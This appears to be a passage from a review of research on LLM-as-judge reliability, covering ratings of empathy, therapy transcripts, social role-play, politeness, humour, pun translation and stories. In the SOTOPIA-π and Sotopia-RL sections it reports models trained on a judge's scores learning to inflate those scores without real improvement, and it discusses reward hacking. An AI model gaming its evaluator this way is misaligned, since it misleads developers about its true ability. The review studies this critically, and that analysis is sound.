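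Three experts answered all 21 questions, giving 1,050 ratings each. Two were senior professors of communication and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three co-wrote the paper. Crowdworkers had already rated three of the collections, and the researchers recruited more for the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the automated judges. Their prompts explained the principles of empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores. The models' ratings agreed with one another about as well as the experts' did, so the main results use only Gemini.

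The table shows weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements most, for ten of the 21 questions. The first column of figures gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, and the other two give the judge's and the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts' median rating.

| What raters scored | Experts with one another | Judge with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
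| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Is relevant to the conversation | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
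| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The judge seems to have been somewhat worse than another expert would have been. It scored 0.60, slightly above an expert's 0.58, but it had an easier target because the experts' median is a pooled label. By the formula for pooled labels, a judge as good as a fourth expert would score about 0.68 here, though this figure is approximate because the formula is for correlations with an average. The judge was still closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were on 18 of the 21 questions.

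The judge also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two sets of kappas was 0.67. For crowdworkers, the equivalent correlation was 0.17. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges are generally reliable where experts are. This is useful for choosing what to ask a judge, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained, so expert agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge will do well on a particular question.

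The medians also give extra weight to one framework, Perceived Empathy, which supplies nine of the 21 questions. The experts' answers to eight of those nine overlapped so much that the questions were nearly redundant, so a judge that does well on one of the eight will probably do well on the others.

### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question that encouraged someone to say more or a piece of practical advice. The judge also did well on these, and even the crowdworkers came closer to the experts on asking questions than on most other qualities.

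Raters find it harder to assess whether a supporter has shown understanding because a transcript doesn't record what the supporter intended or how the other person felt. They have to infer both, and they can reasonably infer different things from the same sentence. On the EPITOME question about communicating an understanding of feelings, two experts agreed at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The judge's 0.59 on that question measures its agreement with the experts' median rating, which often followed those two experts rather than the third.

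The experts might have agreed more if they had practised together. They worked from the same short instructions as the crowdworkers, but researchers in this field normally train raters until they reach a minimum level of agreement. Trained raters using another framework have reached an alpha of 0.73, compared with a median of 0.55 for these experts.

The judge did worst at rating whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, compared with 0.49 among the experts themselves. If dismissive replies were rare, a few mistakes could have lowered the figure this much. But a developer checking a support chatbot would especially want to catch dismissive replies, and the overall median of 0.60 does not show this weakness.

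### Are the experts the right standard?

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

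Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while experts rated what the supporters wrote. Even after up to an hour of training, the EPITOME crowdworkers matched the experts less well than the experts matched one another when rating how supporters explored someone's experiences.

The people who received the replies agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the person who shared the problem also rated how the reply made them feel, on six of the nine questions. Their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowdworkers and 0.11 with the experts. The researchers think recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. Even if they did, the result means that a judge can match experts well without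 showing how recipients feel. On those six questions, the judge's kappa with the crowdworkers was only 0.06 to 0.13.

The choice of statistic can hide such differences. Some researchers split a rating scale in two and report an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. When crowdworkers rated how accepted a reply would make someone feel, their F1 score against one expert's ratings was 16 out of 100 on the full seven-point scale. With the scale split in two, the score averaged 68 and ranged from 45 to 95, depending on where the split fell.

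### Close calls and overall rankings

Much of the same team later tested whether untrained people prefer the conversations that a judge scores highly. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised supporting a chatbot that played someone with a problem, such as losing a job or a parent. GPT-4o scored each conversation on the six Lend an Ear questions. The overall score, which ranges from −12 to 12, adds the three ratings for helpful habits and subtracts the three for unhelpful ones.

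The researchers then chose 150 conversations across the whole range from worst to best. In a preregistered test, whose plan they had published in advance, 150 new people each compared ten pairs and chose the conversation in each pair that would make someone feel more heard.

| Difference in the judge's scores | People who chose the higher-scoring conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% |
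| 10 points | 93% |

When the judge's scores were one point apart, people picked the option it scored higher no more often than chance. But a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all 1,500 human choices had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking by the judge's scores. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the judge's ranking was built from its comparisons of pairs instead. This fits earlier evidence that judges match people better when they compare answers than when they score them, although the ranking from pairs also averaged many more verdicts.

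The two results are compatible because a ranking depends on many comparisons, most of them between conversations of clearly different quality. Before coaching, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so two random conversations would typically differ by four or five points. Each conversation also appeared in about 20 human comparisons, which averages out many odd choices. If all 150 conversations had been similar in quality, the correlations would probably have been much lower.

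A judge like this could sort a large set of conversations into weak, middling and strong ones, but a one-point difference in score is no reason to prefer one conversation to another. People may also disagree about such close pairs, and then no judge could predict their choices well.

The human test also matters because GPT-4o had coached some of the 968 participants on the same principles it later used to score them. Their scores rose by 2.9 points, about one standard deviation of the overall score. Kumar and colleagues estimate that after such an improvement, an independent observer would prefer the later conversation about two thirds of the time. The curve they fitted to people's choices gives a lower figure, about 58%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but less obvious to other people than you would expect from the judge's scores.

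Participants rated themselves much higher than the judge did. After their conversations, 87% reported that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the judge gave ratings that high in only 9% of cases. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated.

### Ratings of psychotherapy sessions

Therapists need some of the same skills, and researchers have used judges to measure them in far more transcripts than people could read. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used 1,610 real therapy sessions in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*. To check the judges, they trained 27 students who had studied psychology or counselling to rate samples. Three students rated each sample for empathy and for how much clients revealed about themselves, and six rated each sample for emotions and for rapport, the bond between therapist and client.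 Gemini 3.5 Flash judged emotions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the other three qualities.

The paper reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of several raters, which is higher than the ICC for one rater. The third column below converts the students' ICC to the value for a single student.

| What raters scored | Students, averaged | One student | Judge and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the client's experiences | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
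| Communicating an understanding of them | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reflecting back what the client said | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Client's self-disclosure | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Rapport | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Nine client emotions | 0.66–0.84 | 0.24–0.46 | 0.66–0.80 |

Individual students agreed most about whether the therapist explored the client's experiences, one of the questions on which Kumar and colleagues' experts also agreed best. The students agreed fairly well about whether the therapist communicated an understanding of those experiences, the EPITOME question on which the experts had disagreed. The students had attended workshops with definitions and practice examples, which may explain why they agreed more than the experts on this question.

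The judge did relatively well on rapport, where individual students agreed with each other less than on empathy or self-disclosure. Its plain correlation with the students' ratings was 0.68. If this is a correlation with their average rating, an additional student would be expected to reach about 0.47. On exploring the client's experiences, the judge's correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.71 expected of an additional student.

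These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers refined their prompts by testing them against human ratings, and they replaced GPT-4o-mini for emotions after its ICCs for fear, anxiety and depression were below 0.50 on the same validation sets. Each part of empathy also had only 50 test samples. Otherwise, the choice of model made little difference. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had overall ICCs between 0.71 and 0.80.

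Chen and colleagues warn that their students were not clinicians, so the results don't show agreement with expert clinical judgement. Some of the ICCs also fall below 0.75, the usual standard for measures that inform clinical decisions. The rapport scores can't replace asking the client, because earlier research found that outside observers and clients often see the same relationship differently, and that the client's view better predicts whether treatment succeeds.

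### When a judge gives nearly everything full marks

People wrote or spoke the replies in these conversations and therapy sessions. A judge may have more trouble rating replies from a strong model, because they are almost always polite, fluent and sensible. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in Japanese. Four models each wrote 100 short dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

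| Model that wrote the dialogues | General empathy: judge | General empathy: people | Sense of security: judge | Sense of security: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek, 32B version | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp, further trained | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow, further trained | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

The judge gave o3-pro averages between 4.97 and 5.00 on all seven qualities, while people gave it 3.87 to 4.57. The judge also exaggerated the differences between models. It rated o3-pro much higher than DeepSeek on empathy, but people rated the two almost the same and gave DeepSeek slightly higher scores for harmlessness and sense of security.

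On individual dialogues, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and 0.37 to 0.65 for the two smaller models. For o3-pro, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16 on four qualities and impossible to calculate on the other three, because the judge gave every dialogue a 5. The four low figures are nearly meaningless. On the quality with the 0.16 correlation, the judge's average was 4.99 over 100 dialogues, so it deducted one point in total and the correlation depends on a single dialogue. Still, the figures show that the judge's scores were no help in finding o3-pro's weaker replies.

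The researchers looked at the dialogues with the largest disagreements. In some, o3-pro had pointed out the patient's mistake and explained that it wasn't too late to correct it. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress first, and some of the constructive suggestions could have put the patient under more pressure. When the researchers prompted Gemini to explain its scores, its explanations emphasised politeness, accuracy and suitable advice. These are consistent with the disagreements, though such explanations may not describe how a model arrived at its scores.

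The researchers conclude that a judge should be more capable than the models it rates. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than o3-pro, which may explain the perfect scores. Another possible explanation is the rating scale, on which a good reply and an excellent one can both get a 5. Asking the judge to compare replies could have distinguished between these explanations.

### GPT-4 as a judge of social role-play

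Besides empathy, social skill includes negotiating, keeping secrets and trying to get one's way without damaging a friendship. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests these abilities through role-play. Two characters, each played by a model or a person, share a situation but have private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller wants $90. They talk for up to 20 turns, and a judge then rates each character on seven qualities, including how far the character achieved its goal.

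The researchers compared GPT-4's ratings of 200 conversations with the average ratings of several crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another (Randolph's kappa, a statistic similar to PABAK, was 0.50). The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the crowdworkers' varied widely depending on the quality being rated.

| Quality | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
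| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Effect on the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

Characters rarely broke social rules or revealed secrets, so most scores on these two qualities were close to the maximum, which tends to lower a correlation. GPT-4 also often gave higher scores on them than any of the human raters did. Like Gemini with dismissive replies, it may have missed bad behaviour that people noticed. When GPT-4 disagreed with people on any quality, it was more likely to score too high than too low.

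Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could replace human raters on some qualities, "with some caution". Its scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on goal achievement, so later researchers used that score most, both to compare models and to train them.

### What happens when a model trains on a judge's scores

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's goal scores to train a small model, Mistral-7B, in two ways. In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to imitate high-scoring conversations between two copies of GPT-4. In self-reinforcement, it learned from its own highest-scoring conversations. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the trained models on difficult scenarios.

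| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as itself after training, an improvement of 2.46 points. People rated the improvement at 1.40 points and still placed the model about a point behind GPT-4. The training had improved the model's social skill, but it had also taught it to do things that raised the scores GPT-4 gave it without impressing people.

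Training a model on imperfect scores can turn a judge's small error into a large one. Suppose a judge slightly overrates characters who announce that everyone is happy with the deal. Among conversations of equal quality, the ones with that announcement score higher and are more likely to enter the training data. The model then learns to make the announcement more often, so the judge overrates more of its conversations.

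Imitating GPT-4 may explain more of the gap than selecting for high scores does. Behaviour cloning added 0.91 points to the gap, while self-reinforcement, which used only the trained model's own conversations, added 0.28 points alone and 0.15 after cloning. GPT-4 may have given higher scores to conversations that sounded like its own. But the cloning data was also selected using GPT-4's scores, so the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

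GPT-4's overestimate grew on the quality used for training but not on every other quality. GPT-4 scored believability 3.00 points higher than humans did before training and 1.91 points higher after. The gap in the overall score, the average of all seven qualities, barely changed. This pattern fits the idea that training on a score makes that score less trustworthy. But each human average comes from only 28 ratings, and the difference of about one point between the trained model and GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant.

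### Later training and checks on outcomes

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* reports that most methods still train social agents on judges' scores.

 This 2026 paper instead rewards models with scores calculated from the rules of the games they play, with no judge involved in training.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, kept the judge but used its scores differently. GPT-4o rated how much each remark contributed to the outcome, and the reward combined scores for several qualities instead of using only the goal score. They argue that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. Their trained model reached a goal score of 8.31 out of 10 on all scenarios and 7.17 on the difficult ones. A judge also gave those scores, so we can't tell from them alone whether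 people would see the same improvement.

Researchers have sometimes cited the 2023 comparison with people to justify using later judges. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) does so for GPT-4o. But that comparison tested an older version of GPT-4 on models that hadn't trained on GPT-4's scores, so it doesn't rule out the problem Wang and colleagues found a year later. The 2025 paper also tried two other judges and cautions that nobody had validated them against people in SOTOPIA. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, tended to give higher scores and was worse at telling good conversations from bad ones.

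Another approach is to check what a conversation achieved. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, wrote 180 everyday scenarios in which two characters must agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. If she can attend, Leo should only review her slides, but if she can't, he should present in her place. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, so an offer to take over may sound kind and still be wrong.

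After each conversation, both characters separately recorded the plan. A program checked that the records matched and met both characters' private conditions, and a judge checked that the conversation supported the plan. Among conversations with a goal score of 8 or more out of 10, 36% failed at least one check. Some of these failures may not mean the goal score was wrong, because it rates how well one character did, not whether the plan works for both.

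Twelve of the 13 models had average goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, but their success rates on the two checks ranged from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on goals (9.61 against 9.54), but its success rate was 52%, compared with 83% for Gemini. Across all 13 models, the rankings by goal score and by success rate still had a Spearman correlation of about 0.78. As in the empathy study, the judge's scores gave a fair overall ranking but were unreliable for comparing models with similar scores.

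A high correlation with outcomes can also be misleading if the judge knows the outcome. In *SocialGym* (2026), models played games with clear winners, and a judge gave the more successful player the higher social score in 92.5% of pairs. The transcripts included the results, so the judge could have scored the winners higher without assessing how they behaved.

Kang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the two checks instead of on goal scores. Its success rate rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. The pass rate rose by 9.6 percentage points on the check that relied on a judge and by 3.3 points on the check by the program. The judges in training and testing were different models from the same Qwen family, so they might share some errors. Two human experts compared 24 pairs of conversations and found the trained model more helpful in eight and the original in five, but this sample is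 too small to settle whether people would notice the difference.

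## How well do judges rate politeness, humour and implied meaning?

A joke or a hint can depend on a single phrase, whereas empathy and negotiation usually develop over a whole conversation. That phrase may be ambiguous on its own. For example, "Close it yourself, then" could be rude or a joke between friends. Norms of politeness also differ between cultures, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*. A judge given only the words may lack the information to tell what the speaker meant.

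Humour is also hard to score because two people can understand a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it's funny, and more context won't change that. Low agreement between a judge and human raters could therefore come from missing information, differences in taste or a poor judge.

### Criticism that depends on a private opinion

Linguists often sort polite language into four strategies. A speaker can be direct ("bald on-record"), build rapport ("positive politeness"), soften an imposition, for example by hedging ("negative politeness"), or hint ("off-record"). *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could recognise these strategies in Werewolf, a game in which players argue about who is secretly a werewolf.

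A model rewrote 13 remarks using each of the four strategies. Two researchers then labelled the 52 results without seeing which strategy each was meant to show. They chose the same label for 43 of them (kappa 0.77), and on those 43 the judge matched their label 91% of the time (kappa 0.88).

The 91% excludes the nine remarks on which the researchers disagreed. The judge could have matched at most one researcher on each of those, so its average agreement with an individual researcher over all 52 remarks must have been between 75% and 84%. The researchers agreed with each other on 83% of them. The judge may have been about as good as another person, but the 91% doesn't show that it was better.

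The judge did worse on 135 pieces of feedback that Zhao and Hawkins (2025) collected for *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In that study, a speaker privately rates someone's performance, such as a piano recital, from 0 to 3 and then comments on it. The judge matched 70% of the human labels (kappa 0.59). It correctly labelled all 31 direct remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

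Li and colleagues attribute the missed hints to a difference in information. The human labellers knew the speaker's private rating, so they could tell that a speaker who called a recital "interesting" after rating it 0 out of 3 was veiling a criticism. Without the rating, the same remark could seem sincere.

This explanation is reasonable, but Li and colleagues did not test it by giving the judge the ratings. It also explains only part of the shortfall. The judge made about 40 errors on this set, 13 of them missed hints. Catching all 13 would have raised its accuracy to about 80%. The other errors were on remarks that people had labelled as positive or negative politeness, where the private rating would less obviously help.

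Researchers could make the comparison fairer by showing the judge the private rating or by hiding it from the human labellers. The first option would test whether the judge can recognise what the speaker was doing, and the second whether it understands the remark as an ordinary listener would. The second suits Werewolf, because the players don't know one another's private opinions either.

Hints were also hard for the two researchers to judge. When the model turned an accusation into a hint, both recognised the hint in 9 of 13 cases, but both thought it kept the original meaning in only one case. In one rewrite, a claim that a player looked like a wolf became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Across all the rewrites, the researchers barely agreed on whether the meaning was the same (kappa 0.14).

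### Interpreting what someone meant

Some judges' instructions discourage reading between the lines. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations, and three people rated each one in a sample of 60, 12 from each model. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement among the human raters, was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

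The judge's overall scores for the five models had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human scores, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). A random ordering of five models would match the human order at least this well about one time in six, so the result does not show whether the judge is useful.

The judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom, so Han and colleagues suggest using judges to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two 10% of the time. One of the two lowest-ranked models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which a judge could notice without understanding the teachers.

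Two excerpts produced some of the largest disagreements between the judge and human raters. In one, an interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information that was "not explicitly stated". In the other, a model turned a few fragments about being a maths teacher into a description of "extensive experience as an educator". People gave that 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

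The judge's criteria partly explain the first disagreement. The judge used a definition of faithfulness from Amazon's evaluation service that required it to look for unsupported information, while the human raters used criteria that favoured answers capturing implied intentions. A judge with the human criteria might have given the answer about the astonished interviewer a higher score. The definition doesn't explain the second disagreement, because the judge was supposed to penalise unsupported details such as "extensive experience".

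To understand satire, readers must recognise irony and work out whom the writer is mocking. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) had three people and an automated judge score 50 explanations of articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical news site, on six criteria. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the three people's average score was 0.78 on whether an explanation identified the target of the satire, but only 0.36 on the quality of the explanation and 0.22 on whether it identified the trope. The judge's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.44 to 0.76 on five of the six criteria.

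The judge's correlation with human ratings of explanation quality was 0.68, which seems too high. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.36, even a judge that knew each explanation's true quality should reach only about √0.36, or 0.60. Differences in strictness between raters probably lowered the ICC, but they don't affect the correlation in the same way. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only about 50 explanations. The 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood the satire, and the result for identifying the target is more trustworthy.

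### Why half the scores can differ when kappa is high

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same joke when the teller and listener swap identities, for example when a rich person tells it to a poor person or the reverse. Five models wrote the listener's replies, and a judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities, none of which was how funny the joke was.

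To check the judges, the researchers collected human ratings of 400 replies, with two people rating each. The table compares the human scores with those of GPT-4o, the main judge, and Llama 3 70B.

| What raters scored | GPT-4o: raw agreement | GPT-4o: weighted kappa | Llama: raw agreement | Llama: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the listener took the joke | 45.2% | 0.85 | 52.8% | 0.82 |
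| Awareness that the joke might offend | 49.8% | 0.71 | 47.5% | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the listener's identity | 35.8% | 0.13 | 26.0% | 0.19 |

Raw agreement counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete mismatch, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores. Suppose people's scores and the judge's are both spread evenly from 1 to 5. If the judge matches half the scores exactly and misses the rest by one point, the average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing the scores at random would give an average of 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88.

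The same errors would lower kappa much more if the scores varied less. If people and the judge each used only 3s and 4s, in equal numbers, matching half the scores would be no better than chance, and kappa would be 0. This partly explains the low figures in the last row. GPT-4o's scores for consistency were tightly clustered, and they were also higher than people's, by more than a point in one of the two conditions.

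GPT-4o exaggerated the effect of identity, which the study was designed to measure, even on the quality with a kappa of 0.85. When a privileged speaker told the joke to a marginalised listener, people scored the listener's acceptance 0.78 points lower than when the roles were reversed, while GPT-4o scored it 1.16 points lower. For awareness that the joke might offend, the human and GPT-4o ratings differed in the same direction, by 0.58 and 1.11 points respectively.

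The human check used only ten jokes across all these identities and settings, so the figures might change with different jokes. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the two human raters agreed with each other in this check, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.60 for awareness of offence reflects a weak judge or a difficult question.

### Which joke is funnier?

People often disagree when they choose between two decent jokes. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines and all agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The automated judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs. *HumorGen* describes this as well above chance, but if ties weren't allowed, random guessing would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

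*HumorRank* (2026) ran a similar test on 90 pairs and found no significant difference between how well its Llama 3.3 70B judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another. A test this small could easily miss a real difference. The paper's method of calculating Krippendorff's alpha also overstates agreement.

That calculation used the name of the model that wrote the winning joke as the label for each verdict. Alpha therefore estimates chance agreement as if raters could choose any model, when each comparison offers only two. Suppose ten models win equally often and two raters choose at random. The raters disagree on half the pairs, but two labels drawn from the whole collection differ 90% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44, when it should be 0. Recording whether the first or second joke won, with the order randomised, would avoid this problem.

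Other tests also found only weak agreement about humour. In Morabito and colleagues' test, the judge's ratings of humorous acronyms had a correlation of 0.156 with people's ratings, and people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.226 with one another. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had five models choose the funniest option in a card game and found that they agreed with one another substantially more than with people. Part of the agreement between models came from a shared bias towards options in certain positions.

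Automated judges also seem to value different qualities in a joke than people do. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. People and three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated answers for funniness and five other qualities. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, but agreement was limited overall. People's funniness ratings were most closely linked to how relatable an answer was, and the models' to how novel it was.

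Differences in taste probably don't explain all of the disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, the raters gave an average of 2.56 to answers that had won the most votes on Japanese humour sites, 1.91 to those with a middling number and 1.23 to those with the fewest. The raters and the sites' voters therefore agreed fairly well about which answers were funnier on average. This shows that human ratings contain a pattern a better judge could learn, although it doesn't measure how well individual raters agreed with each other.

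### Puns that disappear in translation

People agree much more about whether a sentence contains a pun than about whether it's funny. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, tested judges on French translations of English puns. "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus" works in French because *objectif* means both a lens and a goal. A literal translation of another pun might be fluent and accurate but lose the joke.

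Two translation students labelled 598 translations for whether they preserved the meaning and whether they contained wordplay. A translation counted as successful only if it did both. The students' agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.84 for meaning and 0.90 for wordplay. The researchers then asked four models for an overall verdict on each translation and, separately, for verdicts on meaning and wordplay.

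The table covers translations submitted to a 2025 competition. People found wordplay in 44% of them and counted 28% as successful. The kappas are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Found wordplay | Accuracy on wordplay | Kappa on wordplay | Accuracy of overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 70% | 0.42 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 57% | 0.20 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 55% | 0.17 | 70% |
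| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 49% | 0.08 | 63% |

The overall verdicts look more accurate than most of the wordplay verdicts, but a judge that rejected every translation would also be right 72% of the time. Llama nearly did this on a smaller 2023 set, approving only 3% of the professional translations. People had counted all of those as successful, but no automated judge approved more than 43% of them. Qwen approved professional and literal translations about equally often.

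Asking separate questions didn't make the judges reliable, but it exposed two errors that an overall verdict hides. The judges credited literal translations with puns they didn't have, and they often marked down professional translations for changing the meaning. A translator may have to change the meaning slightly to make a pun work, so a judge that rewards a close match will tend to penalise good translations.

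Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the judges may have labelled French translations as puns because the English originals were puns. If so, the English original misled them, whereas the politeness judge had too little information. Showing the judges only the French sentence would test this.

A much simpler program ranked translation systems better. It checks whether a translation contains any of the words that carry the double meaning in human translations of the same pun. On the 2023 set, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with human success rates, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 for Gemini when they used a standard prompt for finding translation errors, which has no category for lost wordplay. Nine of the twelve sets of translations mixed professional and literal translations, which made the ranking easier, but the program also reached 0.95 on nine real systems from 2025.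 Its main weakness is that it can miss a pun that no human translator had thought of.

### Stories and literary style

Judges have done better at choosing between stories than between jokes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched those preferences 73% of the time. Models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%, so varied taste doesn't explain all of Claude's errors. But the trained models may have learned what Reddit users like, which could differ from what other readers want.

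Agreement can be much lower on narrower qualities. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings. For surprise, the Kendall correlation was 0.01, so the judge's score did not help predict how surprising a reader would find a story. Correlations for seven other qualities were statistically significant but weak.

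*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Two people agreed closely on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their average better than GPT-4o did. The paper checked human and machine writing separately. Otherwise, if people rated one kind of text higher, a judge could get a good correlation just by recognising machine writing.

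A judge's measured accuracy on creative writing also depends on which pairs of texts are used to test it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts, including poetry, scripts and humour, that trained evaluators had scored from 0 to 3. It keeps a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Two of three evaluators will always prefer the same text unless someone gives a tie, so the one-point minimum probably removes more of the close calls. A judge is likely to be more accurate on the remaining pairs than on two similarly good poems.

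## What does a multiple-choice score show about a model's own answers?

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, so it avoids the trouble judges have with hints, jokes and puns. But the model only has to choose from a list of options, which chatbot users rarely provide. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

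### How a program reads the model's choice

One scoring method lists the options with letters and takes the letter the model writes or the one it gives the highest probability. Another, cloze scoring, doesn't show the model the options. It calculates how probable each option's full text is as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable one. Cloze scoring works only if researchers can see the model's probabilities. They usually can't with closed models, so they ask those models to write their choice, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) explains.

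A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of an option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it and short options have an advantage. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual corrections. One divides the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. Another compares the option's probability with its probability when the question is missing:

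$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(w_j \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}) \qquad \ell_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell}{n} \qquad \ell_{\text{prior}} = \ell - \log P(w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

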